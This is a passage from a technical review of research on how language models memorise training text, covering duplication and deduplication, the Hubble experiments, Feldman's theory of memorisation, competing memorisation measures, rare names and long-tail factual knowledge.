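Carlini and colleagues also gave the prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on different text. It completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Most of GPT-2's successes were number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases, so its 6% is a rough estimate of how much GPT-Neo could complete by ordinary prediction.

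The trend was less regular in T5. Passages with 138 to 158 copies were extractable more often than passages with 159 to 196, because many in the lower group were mostly blank space. Comparing passages by copy count can therefore mislead if they aren't equally easy to predict.

Repetition has a much steeper effect when models generate text without a prompt. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, searched such output for 100-character strings from the training text. Models produced a string that appeared 10 times in the training text about 1,000 times as often as a string that appeared once. Kandpal and colleagues don't explain why the increase is so large, but part of the reason may be that a passage's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token in a 40-token passage goes from a probability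 of 0.75 to 0.9, the whole passage becomes about 1,500 times as likely.

### Removing duplicates

Text collected from the web contains much repetition. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found a 61-word sentence about wedding designs that occurred 61,036 times in C4. They removed repeated strings of 50 or more tokens, and separately tried removing near-duplicate documents. Without deduplication, over 1% of the tokens a model wrote unprompted were part of memorised passages. Deduplication cut this about tenfold without making the model worse at predicting new text.

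Deduplication never removes every copy. For passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original C4, Carlini and colleagues could extract 3.6% of them from a model trained on that dataset and 1.2% from one trained on a version without exact duplicates. For passages with more than about 100 copies, deduplication didn't help, probably because slightly altered copies remained.

Near-copies of a passage can differ in the names they contain. Lee and colleagues observed that many near-duplicates were computer-generated pages, identical except for places, businesses, products and dates. An online directory might likewise use one paragraph for thousands of people and change only the name. If the name interrupts every run of 50 tokens, a search for exact duplicates will leave all those pages in place. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Shilov and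 colleagues which found that near-copies add about 0.8 times as much to memorisation as exact ones. From such a directory, a model would mostly memorise the shared wording, and each name would appear in only one copy.

### Hubble and the effect of corpus size

Naturally duplicated passages are often licences, adverts or famous quotations, so they differ from unduplicated ones in many ways. To isolate the effect of copying, *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) chose passages at random and decided how many copies of each to insert. The team trained eight models, one for each combination of two sizes (1 or 8 billion weights), two amounts of training text (100 or 500 billion tokens) and two versions of that text (with or without the insertions).

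The inserted material included book extracts, Wikipedia passages, biographies and test questions. Each item appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, although some smaller sets used fewer of these counts. Wei and colleagues first removed 7,540 documents that overlapped with the insertions, to keep the counts accurate. The insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller collection and 0.016% of the larger one.

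The table shows how well the loss distinguishes inserted items from similar ones that the researchers held back. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every inserted item had a lower loss than every held-back one. All four columns are for models trained on 500 billion tokens. The book extracts come from little-read books.

| Copies | Book extracts, 1B model | Book extracts, 8B model | Biographies, 1B model | Biographies, 8B model |
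|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Inserting a book extract only once had almost no measurable effect. The score on these extracts was 0.54, which is hardly different from chance, as the 8B model without insertions scored 0.52 on them despite never having trained on them.

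Exact reproduction takes more copies of a passage than a detectable drop in loss does. For Wikipedia passages in the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens, the loss was measurably lower at 4 copies, but the extraction test showed no effect until 16 copies.

The main finding is that more training data dilutes the effect of repetition. With the same number of copies, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than models trained on 100 billion on nearly every task. One likely reason is that the copies are further apart with more training data, so the model has more time to forget each one before the next. Sixteen evenly spread copies come about 3,000 training steps apart in the shorter run and about 15,000 apart in the longer one.

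Dilution only works if the additional text doesn't contain the passage. If a developer collects five times as many web pages and finds five times as many copies of a licence, the licence's share of the text hasn't changed.

Wei and colleagues also trained six 1B models in which the copies appeared only during part of training. When all the copies appeared in the first quarter, the final model had not memorised the passages. When they appeared in the last quarter, the final model had memorised more than a model trained on the same copies spread throughout training. The copies were equally close together in the first and last quarters, so the difference between those two runs must come from timing. For passages with 256 copies, memorisation rose while the copies were appearing, peaked after the last one and then declined.

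Eichin and colleagues, by contrast, observed that Pythia memorised many passages early in training. The two results are compatible if copies of those passages kept appearing later, since Hubble forgot its early passages only after the copies stopped.

### Memorising a passage after one occurrence

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, examined apparent exceptions, passages that a model could reproduce even though they seemed very rare. In the largest Pythia model they tested, with 6.9 billion weights, 94% of the memorised sequences they sampled occurred at least once per 5 million training examples. They read the other 6% and concluded that the model had not memorised any of them from a single occurrence.

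Of these, 54% were templates in which the prompt already supplied the variable part. Another 21% were variants of more common text that an exact search had missed, 17% continued an obvious pattern such as a number sequence, and 8% combined familiar phrases. A rare name can easily appear in such a template. If the prompt contains a programmer's name and the start of a standard licence, the model can copy the name and reproduce the licence without having memorised that programmer's version.

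Huang and colleagues then continued Pythia's training with new passages added, all written after its original training text had been collected. After a passage occurred once in a batch of 128 examples, the 6.9-billion-weight model could reproduce at most about 12 tokens of it in a row, or about 5 if they had shuffled the passage's tokens. Larger batches weakened the effect, and Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024. When a passage appeared several times, later versions of the model memorised longer stretches than earlier versions did from the same number of copies.

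In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) found a similar improvement with meaningless data. They trained models on 100,000 random sequences of 100 zeros and ones, with frequencies that followed Zipf's law. Their 12-layer models memorised a sequence 100 times rarer than another after seeing only about 1/25 as many copies, though those copies took about four times as long to accumulate. By then the models had become better at memorising. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the sequences with new ones halfway through training, the models learned the new set faster than they had learned the first.

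Their largest one-layer model even memorised some sequences after a single presentation. This doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues, because the test was much easier. A sequence counted as memorised if the model predicted 90% of its digits correctly when given the true preceding digits each time, and random guessing would get half of them right. The models also had no task other than memorising random sequences. Still, both studies give a reason besides forgetting why a copy late in training may matter more than an early one.

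### Fluent text that looks memorised

Low loss on a training sentence is weak evidence that a model remembers it. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, took sentences of 10 to 16 words from the middle of six well-known novels and looked up exactly how often each occurred in the training text of OLMo-2 and Pythia. For comparison, Nik Khah changed one word in some of the sentences, such as "house" to "cottage", and checked that the changed sentences didn't occur in OLMo-2's training text.

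OLMo-2 models gave the original a lower loss in more than 90% of the pairs, and its tokens were on average about 1.5 times as probable as those of the altered version. This advantage was about the same for originals with one copy as for those with a hundred, so it more likely arose because the novelist's word fitted the sentence better than because the models had memorised it. The advantage did grow with model size for 12 famous lines, which had a median of 1,192 copies. But famous lines are common everywhere, so it is hard to separate the effect of copying from whatever else makes them easy to predict.

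In another test, Nik Khah compared the loss on the same sentence in an OLMo-2 model and a Pythia model of similar size. This should largely cancel out how easy the sentence is to predict, leaving the effect of how often each model had trained on it. Among sentences from the same novel, the correlation between the difference in the number of training copies and the difference in loss was only −0.08 for models with about 7 billion weights and −0.07 for those with 12 to 13 billion. The second correlation was not statistically significant.

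Hubble's randomised passages show a much clearer effect at 64 copies. Part of the difference may come from length, since Hubble's book extracts are 1,000 characters long and provide far more context than a short sentence. Nik Khah's counts also miss copies with different punctuation, which would make any relationship harder to detect. The faint correlation therefore doesn't mean that dozens of copies have no effect on longer passages.

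Predictable text also inflates scores on the extraction test. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), OLMo-3-32B completed 1.6% of a set of Python functions almost word for word, but a comparison model not trained on them completed 1.2%. Researchers can reduce this problem when they design an experiment. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) divided book excerpts into 12 groups with 1 to 128 exposures and made sure that the groups were about equally predictable before training.

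In *Beyond Frequency*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that what matters is not only frequency but also redundancy, meaning how much of a text one could remove without losing the meaning. They classed passages from Pythia's training text as memorised or not by how much the model's output overlapped with the real continuation. As the repetition count rose from 0 to 60, the overlap rose only from 0.95 to 0.99 for memorised passages, but fell from 0.18 to zero for the others.

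Zhang and colleagues sorted passages into memorised and unmemorised groups by the same score they then compared, so memorised passages had to score highly at every repetition count. Repetition mainly moves passages from one group to the other. Their comparison leaves this effect out, so it doesn't show that repetition has little effect on memorisation.

Their results on redundancy are also hard to interpret. They report that about 79% of memorised passages had low redundancy, yet conclude that more redundant content is more memorable. The published formula for redundancy has a reversed sign, so it gives higher values to more varied text. If the analysis used the formula as printed, the "low" and "high" redundancy labels would be swapped.

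### What repetition means for a name

A name alone may retrieve little of a memorised passage, as Hubble's biographies show. Wei and colleagues invented people such as Dora Sloan and gave each a short biography with a birthplace, university, email address and other details. With 16 copies of a biography in its training data, the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens supplied a missing detail with nearly 100% accuracy when the prompt contained the rest of the biography. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt contained only the name. For example, the model could complete a person's random identification code after the full biography, but it continued with a generic statement after the name alone. The exception was email addresses, which the models could often produce from any of the prompts.

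A correct answer may not come from the biography either, because even the models without the insertions could sometimes guess a person's nationality from the name.

A model is therefore unlikely to reproduce the passage around a name that occurs in only one document, if that document appears once in the training text. The risk is higher if the training text is small, if training passes over it many times, or if the document comes near the end of training. Hubble's thresholds don't apply directly to current chat models. These are generally larger, so they can memorise a passage from fewer copies, but they also train on far more text, which weakens the effect of each copy.

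If a name occurs once in each of 1,000 different documents, it occurs 1,000 times in total, but each passage has a repetition count of one. The model has little chance of reciting any of the passages, although it may learn facts that several of them share. Hubble provides some evidence of this, because at high repetition counts an 8B model trained on reworded biographies was better at answering questions from the name alone than one trained on exact copies.

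If the name instead occurs in 1,000 copies of one document, the model may recite the passage with the name in its proper place. The name's frequency count would be the same if it occurred in 1,000 different documents, but here the training text shows it in only one context. Overfitting the name itself therefore seems most plausible in this case. None of these studies measures how well a model predicts new sentences containing such a name. Deduplication would prevent most of the recitation, but it would also reduce the name's count from 1,000 to one.

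## Whether passages with rare words are memorised more

If every passage in a training collection occurs once, repetition can't explain which ones a model memorises. Suppose one passage is a sentence about a Mary and another is a sentence about a Maryam. The rarer name, Maryam, could make its sentence harder to memorise because the model has learned less about the name, but it could also make the sentence easier to retrieve because few other sentences contain it.

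A large model can store very little about the average passage. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random sequences of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, and found that the models could store about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a recent model they mention, with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, could store about 29 billion bits, or 0.1 bits for every 50 training tokens. Specifying a 50-token passage exactly takes about 166 bits, even using the predictions of a model with a perplexity of 10. The 8-billion-weight model could therefore store at most about 0.06% of its training passages word for word, even if it stored nothing else.

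### Why accurate learning can require memorisation

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave a mathematical reason for a learner to memorise rare examples. Many image and text classifiers match the given labels on 95% to 100% of their training examples, including some that people had mislabelled, but label only 50% to 80% of new examples correctly. Feldman showed that such close fitting, which classical theory treats as overfitting, can be the best available strategy when the data contain many small groups.

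The theory concerns labels. It defines how far a learner has memorised an example's label as

memorisation = Pr(correct label, trained with the example) − Pr(correct label, trained without it)

Suppose a program learns from 1,000 examples which country a place is in, and the names give no clue. Half of all questions are about 500 towns, each the subject of one question in 1,000. The other half are about 500,000 hamlets, each the subject of one question in a million. If the training examples follow the same proportions, about 184 towns and 500 hamlets will appear exactly once.

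Remembering the 184 towns lets the program answer 18.4% of future questions. Remembering the 500 hamlets lets it answer only 0.05%, because hardly any of them will come up again. A program that could tell towns from hamlets could forget the hamlets and lose almost no accuracy. But all 684 places have occurred once, and nothing in the data shows which are towns. Forgetting them all would lower the program's accuracy by about 18 percentage points, apart from lucky guesses, so it has to remember the hamlets too to avoid that loss.

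Feldman's general result is

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × expected number of one-off examples the learner gets wrong

Here τ₁ is the share of future questions that a group can be expected to account for, given that it occurred once in training. If α is a group's frequency, n the number of training examples and E an average over the possible frequencies, then

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

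In the example with towns and hamlets, τ₁ is about 0.00027, so each forgotten place adds 0.027 percentage points to the error on average. Feldman also calculated τ₁ for 50,000 items that follow Zipf's law and n = 50,000 training examples. About 17% of the examples occur once, and each one the learner gets wrong adds at least 0.47/n to its error, so getting them all wrong would add at least about 8 percentage points. Feldman gives a total of about 7 points for a task with ten equally common labels, presumably because a guess would be right a tenth of the time.

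The result assumes that the learner has no advance information about how common any particular group is, and that it can't infer a one-off example's label from the other examples. The basic version also assumes that all labels are correct. If the observed label is only the most likely one, by a margin κ, the error added by not fitting it is multiplied by κ. For data such as photographs, which never recur exactly, Feldman also assumes that a learner's prediction for one member of a group carries over to the others.

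A learner may have more clues for telling rare but valid examples from outliers than the theory assumes. Li and colleagues describe tests for this, such as whether separately trained models agree about an example. If such tests are reliable, a learner could memorise the valid examples and not the outliers.

Some evidence comes from training methods with strict privacy guarantees, which limit how much any one example can affect the model. Feldman cites a study in which such methods lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. These methods also add noise to training, so the loss of memorisation may not explain the whole drop.

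The argument applies only partly to text. One can treat the preceding text as the example and the next token as its label, but Feldman's model gives each group a single correct label. That works for a fixed fact, such as the birthplace of a particular Maryam, but not for a new sentence, where many words could follow "Maryam". After training on one sentence about a swimming coach called Maryam, a good model should make words about swimming only slightly more likely to follow the name.

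A passage with a rare word may still belong to a common type of text. For example, an obituary may contain an unusual surname but otherwise follow a standard pattern, which the model can learn from thousands of other obituaries. The model would then have to memorise only the surname and a few details.

### When a learner has to store a whole example

*When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2021) extended the argument from labels to whole examples. One of its tasks is a simplified version of predicting text. Each group has an identifier and a hidden string of d random bits. A training example consists of the identifier, the string up to a random point, and the next bit. In the test, the learner gets the identifier and the string up to another random point, and has to predict the next bit.

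If the learner has one example from a group, a test question could ask for any bit in it. The learner doesn't know which, so it has to keep them all. Brown and colleagues proved that, for a single group without noise, a learner whose error is within a small ε of the lowest possible must store at least

(d + 1)/2 × (1 − h(2ε)) bits

The average length of the training example is (d + 1)/2, and h is the binary entropy function, with h(0) = 0 and h(1/2) = 1. The learner must store the entire example to have no extra error, and by the formula it must still store about 86% of it with an extra error of one percentage point.

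A rare name could work like the identifier in this task, by indicating which stored string to retrieve. "Mary" would be a poor identifier because it occurs in too many passages.

Brown and colleagues also showed that an accurate learner may have to store details that are irrelevant to the task. In a second task, each example mixes a few informative bits with many random ones, and the learner can't tell which are which from a single example. With several examples from the same group, it can identify the informative bits, because they stay the same, and discard the rest. The amount it has to store can therefore fall as the training data grow.

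The proofs assume that the groups are independent, so nothing learned about one group helps with another. Brown and colleagues call this a significant simplification for natural language. Passages share grammar, phrases and facts, so a model needs to store only what it can't predict from other passages. The results also concern how much information the model contains, not how easily anyone could extract it.

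Neither theory predicts that memorising an example harms accuracy when it is the only one from its group and its label is probably right. Memorising it improves predictions about the group if the example is useful, and otherwise makes almost no difference. Feldman notes that memorising a mislabelled example can do harm when the data contain many others from the same group, because the learner could have inferred the correct label from those.

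### Different measures of memorisation

Raw loss doesn't separate memorisation from ordinary prediction, so several newer measures estimate excess memorisation, which is how much better a model predicts a passage than would be expected if it hadn't trained on it. The measures use different baselines for this expected performance.

Counterfactual memorisation extends Feldman's definition to whole passages by comparing models trained with and without the passage. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) calculates it from log probabilities, so the score is the average loss of models trained without the passage minus the average loss of models trained with it. An exact calculation requires retraining the model for every passage.

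Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, propose a stricter measure called contextual memorisation. When a model trains on all the data except one passage, its loss on that passage usually falls at first, then rises again if the model starts to overfit. Under this measure, a model that trains on the passage has memorised it only if its loss falls below the lowest loss reached without it.

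Morris and colleagues define unintended memorisation as the number of bits that a model saves in encoding a passage, compared with a reference model. They estimate it from the probabilities that the two models give the passage:

unintended memorisation = log₂(p_model / p_reference), or zero if this is negative

For real text, the reference is a model trained on a much larger collection that includes the passage, so the reference has had some exposure to it.

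Tiwari and colleagues' prior-aware measure needs only one model. It splits a passage into a beginning and an ending, then compares the ending's probability after its own beginning with its average probability after random beginnings from the training text. The ending counts as memorised only if the first probability is high enough and the ratio of the first to the second exceeds a threshold.

The table applies these measures to two invented sentences. For the prior-aware ratio, the ending is just the name.

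| Quantity | "Mary" sentence | "Maryam" sentence |
|---|---|---|
| T: loss after training on the sentence | 30 | 40 |
| W: loss at the same stage without training on it | 33 | 52 |
| B: lowest loss at any stage without training on it | 32 | 48 |
| R: loss in the reference model | 31 | 46 |
| q: probability of the name after its own beginning | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| q₀: average probability of the name after random beginnings | 0.0001 | 0.0000001 |
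| Counterfactual memorisation, W − T | 3 | 12 |
| Contextual memorisation, (B − T)/B | 6% | 17% |
| Unintended memorisation, (R − T)/ln 2 | 1.4 bits | 8.7 bits |
| Prior-aware ratio, q/q₀ | 200 | 20,000 |

The model has a lower raw loss on the sentence about Mary, but it has memorised more of the sentence about Maryam by all four measures of excess memorisation. The numbers are invented, but real data could easily show the same pattern. Loss can't fall below zero, so counterfactual memorisation can't exceed W. A sentence of common words usually has a low W, which leaves less for the model to memorise.

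Another reason the prior-aware ratio favours rare names is that a model can copy them from earlier in a passage. If the beginning mentions Maryam and the name is needed again, its probability will be high after that beginning and tiny after random ones. The ratio will then be very large even if the model has never trained on the passage. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio tends to be higher in collections where particular sequences are rarer.

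### Raw loss and added memorisation pressure

Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, used a modified loss to push models towards memorisation. For part of the loss, they divide the model's scores for all tokens by 0.1 before turning them into probabilities, which exaggerates the differences between tokens. A setting called α controls the mixture:

total loss = (1 − α) × ordinary loss + α × sharpened loss

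They then sorted passages from the training text into three equal groups by how common their tokens were, and matched the groups for length. The table shows the loss on the second part of a passage, given the first.

| Tokens in the passage | Loss at α = 0 | Loss at α = 0.8 | Fall in loss | Fall as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 32.40 | 27.21 | 5.19 | 16% |
| Medium | 31.89 | 26.58 | 5.31 | 17% |
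| Rare | 36.76 | 29.69 | 7.07 | 19% |

Zhang and Emami conclude that frequent sequences are easier to memorise. The passages with rare tokens do have the highest loss at both settings, but the medium group has the lowest, so loss doesn't fall steadily as frequency rises. In the table, the passages with rare tokens also gained most from the added pressure, even in percentage terms, although Zhang and Emami write that frequent sequences benefit most.

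Neither comparison isolates memorisation. Rare words are harder to predict in any passage, so they should raise the loss at α = 0 even if the model has memorised nothing. The fall in loss could also come from generally better prediction. The sharpened loss can make gradients up to ten times larger, which may have an effect similar to longer training. Since models learn rare tokens late, longer training alone could improve prediction of those tokens most.

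One of Zhang and Emami's checks adds to this doubt. They compared a GPT-2 model's perplexity on its training examples with its perplexity on new ones. The gap shrank from 5.70 at α = 0 to 0.58 at α = 1, and they interpret this shrinkage as stronger memorisation. But memorisation should widen the gap, because it lowers perplexity mainly on the training examples.

Other results suggest that α does affect memorisation. When Zhang and Emami repeatedly showed models 50 questions from each of several tests, accuracy on those questions rose with α but stayed almost flat on the remaining questions. There is no similar comparison with new passages for the three frequency groups. If loss also fell by about 7 on new passages with rare tokens, the improvement would not be due to memorising particular passages.

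### Rare words in deduplicated text

Morris and colleagues come closest to holding the repetition count fixed. They divided web text into sequences of 64 tokens, removed all duplicates and trained models on the rest. For each sequence, they compared unintended memorisation with a score for how rare its words were:

rarity score = average over the words of log(number of sequences / occurrences of the word)

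Morris and colleagues found that among sequences with some unintended memorisation, those with rarer words had more. They call the correlation strong but don't give a coefficient. The sequence with the highest rarity score, a piece of Japanese text, had the third-highest memorisation. The model could reproduce the whole sequence from a single token, which fits the idea that a rare token can identify a passage.

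However, the result mostly reflects text in foreign writing systems. The 20 sequences with the highest rarity scores were all wholly or partly in Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew or Greek, although the training text was mainly English. Of the 20 most memorised sequences, 17 contained tokens from other languages. A Japanese sentence in this training text differs from an English sentence about Maryam in far more than the frequency of one word, because the model can predict most of the English sentence from what it has learned elsewhere but has little other Japanese text to learn from.

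The published scores also can't come from the formula as printed, because the logarithm would keep every score below 20 and the highest is about 78,554. Without the logarithm, scores this large are possible, and a few words that occur only once can dominate the average. The scores may therefore mainly identify sequences full of tokens that occur almost nowhere else, which is a much narrower finding than a steady rise in memorisation as words become rarer.

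Morris and colleagues give two sizes for the training set, 2¹⁶ (65,536) and 260,000 sequences. The larger is more plausible, because they say the model trained on more data than it could store. The model had 20 million weights, so at 3.6 bits per weight it could store about 72 million bits. With 65,536 sequences, the data would exceed that only if each token carried more than 17 bits of information, far more than tokens in ordinary text carry. With 260,000 sequences, 4.3 bits per token would be enough.

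The model may have trained many times on a sequence with a repetition count of one. In their experiments on random data, Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps with 2,048 sequences per step. If they used the same schedule here, the model trained on each of the 260,000 sequences nearly 8,000 times. A large language model may train on an unrepeated passage only once or a few times, so it has much less opportunity to memorise it.

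The same study provides evidence that memorisation of unrepeated text becomes hard to detect as the training data grow. With very small datasets, the models could complete every training sequence from its first 32 tokens. As the datasets grew, the share they could complete fell until it was almost the same as for new sequences. At that point, the models' general ability to predict text could explain their successful completions of training sequences.

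### Reciting, reconstructing and recollecting

Rare tokens seem to have the opposite effect when memorisation is measured by exact reproduction. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) studied passages that Pythia models could continue exactly for 32 tokens after a 32-token prompt. They class a reproduced passage as recitation if it has at least six duplicates in the training text, reconstruction if it follows a simple repeating or counting pattern, and recollection otherwise. Recollection made up 4.5% of the reproduced passages in the smallest model (70 million weights) and 11.3% in the largest (12 billion).

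Among the passages with few duplicates and no simple pattern, the models were more likely to reproduce those without rare tokens. Prashanth and colleagues suggest that rare tokens are harder to memorise because the model gives them a low probability to begin with.

This is consistent with the results for unintended memorisation. Suppose that training on one passage raises the probability of "Maryam" at one position from 0.0001 to 0.1, and that training on another raises the probability of "Mary" from 0.2 to 0.6. The loss falls by 6.9 for "Maryam" but by only 1.1 for "Mary", so the model has memorised more about the rare name. But at a probability of 0.1, "Maryam" may not be the most likely token, so the model can still fail to reproduce the passage exactly. Greedy decoding is certain to choose "Mary", because no other token can be more likely when its probability is 0.6.

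Prashanth and colleagues report that a 2023 translation study by Dankers and others linked counterfactual memorisation to rare tokens, long sequences and words split into many pieces. They write that their own results confirm the role of rare tokens, but the translation study links rare tokens to more counterfactual memorisation, while theirs links them to less exact reproduction.

The position of the rare word may matter as well. Prashanth and colleagues describe calculating token frequencies for the continuation, which the model has to produce. They found more recollection when prompts were unpredictable, and suggest that an unusual prompt can act as a unique index to one passage. They also cite Tirumala and colleagues' finding that models memorise nouns and numbers first, using them as identifiers for individual passages. A rare name in the prompt could therefore help a model recall a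 passage, while a rare name in the continuation could make exact recall harder. Prashanth and colleagues didn't test this with names.

This comparison doesn't fully control for repetition either. Passages in the recollection group can have up to five duplicates, and passages with more duplicates were more likely to be reproduced. Many of the recollected passages were legal or religious texts, which often exist in slightly different versions. A passage with common words may also have more near-copies than one with rare words, and those copies, rather than the common words, would make it easier to reproduce.

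### Names of people, places and organisations

Tiwari and colleagues tested names more directly, using 50 passages from WikiText that each ended in the name of a person, place, organisation or something similar. The names ranged from "United States of America", which occurs about 500 times, to "Starlicide", which occurs once. They trained a small GPT-2 model on all the text, then trained 50 more versions, each with one of the passages removed from the text. Other passages containing the same name stayed in.

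Across the 50 passages, counterfactual memorisation and the logarithm of the prior-aware ratio had a correlation of 0.71. Part of this agreement is automatic, because both scores subtract a baseline from the same number, the log probability of the name in the full model. The published correlation also doesn't take the frequency of the names into account. The experiment therefore supports using the prior-aware ratio, which takes less compute, to rank passages, but doesn't show that models memorise rare names more.

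In larger tests on Meta's Llama and OPT models, Tiwari and colleagues gave the models 50 tokens of a training passage and examined the probability of the four-token name that followed. Up to 90% of the names that passed a simple test of high probability failed the prior-aware test, many of them names of countries, politicians and celebrities. The names with the highest prior-aware ratios were obscure, such as "Autonomie Club", and a web search found few other uses of them.

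A raw probability test would suggest that models mainly memorise well-known names, while the prior-aware test mainly picks out obscure ones. The second result follows partly from how the test is defined, because an obscure name has a low average probability. Copying from the preceding text may also contribute. The highest-ranked example ends in "South Atlantic Sea Zone", and the text just before it contains "Sea Zone".

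### Rare combinations of common tokens

Ghosh and colleagues used artificial languages, in which they could control how often each string occurred. The strings consist of familiar symbols such as digits, and grammatical rules determine how likely each combination is. A rare string resembles the name Maryam in being an uncommon combination of common tokens. But the experiments vary how often the whole string occurs, so they don't isolate the effect of a rare word in an unrepeated passage.

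In one experiment, Ghosh and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, on a language that contained three strings of different frequencies. Measured by a fixed loss threshold of 0.2, the model began to memorise the most frequent string after 6 passes through the data, the middle one after 10 and the rarest after 12. The order was reversed under two other measures, counterfactual and contextual memorisation.

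The order reverses because a frequent string uses rules that many other strings also use. The model can learn to predict much of it without training on it. This lowers the baseline, so the string's loss has to fall further before it counts as memorised under these measures. Ghosh and colleagues found an exception to this reversal in another artificial language.

Ghosh and colleagues also compared larger groups of strings, the most frequent 10% and the least frequent 10%. Contextual and counterfactual memorisation were almost equal in the two groups, although the frequent strings still looked more memorised when measured by raw loss. This is evidence against a general rule that rarer items have more excess memorisation. Contextual memorisation is a percentage of the baseline loss, which partly removes the advantage difficult passages have in measures that count bits.

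As the number of training strings rose from 16 to 1,024, more of them fell below the fixed loss threshold, but contextual and counterfactual memorisation declined. The model had become better at predicting new strings, so less of its success on the training strings depended on having trained on them.

### What would count as overfitting

Ghosh and colleagues describe contextual memorisation as local overfitting to a string. This report's definition of overfitting also requires worse performance on new examples. A high contextual memorisation score shows only that training on a passage helped the model predict that passage.

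To test for overfitting of a rare name, a researcher could train one model with a passage about Maryam and another without it, then compare them on a new sentence that also contains the name:

harm = loss on the new sentence, trained with the passage − loss on the new sentence, trained without it

Suppose the passage describes a swimming coach called Maryam and the new sentence describes a judge with the same name. If training on the passage raises the loss on the new sentence from 50 to 53, the model has overfitted the name to its earlier context. If the loss falls to 49, the model has learned something that carries over, perhaps that Maryam is a first name. Showing that rarity matters would also require the loss to rise more for rare names than for common ones in similar passages.

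Feldman describes a later study with Chiyuan Zhang that made this kind of comparison for images. Removing certain memorised training images substantially lowered accuracy on similar test images but had little effect on other test images. In those cases, memorising a rare example helped with new examples of the same kind, as the theory predicts.

Ghosh and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of harm in language models. As training continued, the loss on new strings first fell and then rose, which is overfitting. They reduced it by temporarily leaving out the training strings with the lowest loss. This kept the loss low for new strings of the more frequent kinds, and a version that needed more computation worked across all frequencies. Removing duplicates from the training data was less effective. But these models trained repeatedly on small sets of strings, and the harm wasn't confined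 to rare ones.

The difference between counterfactual and contextual memorisation can also show how much overfitting to other passages raises the loss on a passage. In the invented example, the loss on the Maryam sentence without training on it fell to a low of 48, then rose to 52 by the time of the comparison. The counterfactual memorisation score of 12 includes this increase of 4, which comes from overfitting to other passages. For the Mary sentence, the increase was 1. A study of real text could compare these increases for passages with rare and common names, but it would still have to find out whether other passages with the same name had caused them.

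None of these studies tests whether training on a passage with a rare word harms a model's performance on new text containing that word. Morris and colleagues, Zhang and Emami, and Prashanth and colleagues all relate rare words to performance on the training passages. Tiwari and colleagues retrained 50 models, each with one passage removed, but compared them with the full model only on the removed passages. Comparing them on new sentences containing the name from the removed passage could provide a first test of whether that passage had helped or harmed performance, because the other uses of the name remained in the training data.

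## What models know about rarely mentioned people

A model may be able to answer questions about a person even if it can't recite any passage about them. Whether it can answer a question depends partly on how many training documents connect the person with the fact. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) estimated that number for several training collections and compared it with the accuracy of models trained on them. The models date from 2022 or earlier, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

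### Counting documents that contain the question and the answer

The questions came from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two large sets of factual questions. A document counted as relevant to the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?" if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. Kandpal and colleagues searched 2.1 terabytes of text with an entity linker, a program that matches phrases to entries in a database of people, places and things. The linker can in principle distinguish the poet from other people called Dante.

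The count of relevant documents is approximate, because a document can mention Dante and Florence without saying where he was born. The researchers read one relevant document for each of 300 questions. A third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some useful information.

BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. The number of documents that mentioned the subject of the question also correlated with accuracy overall, but not among questions with fewer than five relevant documents. How often a name occurs is therefore a poor guide to whether a model knows a particular obscure fact about that person.

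Questions with few relevant documents aren't harder to understand. Kandpal and colleagues looked at how well people answered Natural Questions items with the background text in front of them, and people did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. This comparison doesn't rule out that the answers to questions about famous subjects are easier to guess.

For a more direct test, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on C4, then trained another after removing every document relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of C4. The sample included 100 questions from each band of document counts, such as 10 to 100 or 100 to 1,000.

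Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, which is good evidence that the original model knew the answers because of those documents. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, but that made it only slightly worse overall. Accuracy hardly changed on questions with few relevant documents, because the original model had already answered most of them wrongly. The experiment therefore can't show how much one or two documents help a model learn about an obscure person.

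### How recent models do on obscure subjects

Newer models still do worse on obscure subjects, though few of the tests are specifically about people. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) measured the factual accuracy of long answers about subjects of varying popularity. GPT-5 scored 0.74 to 0.88 on popular subjects and 0.50 to 0.63 on rare ones.

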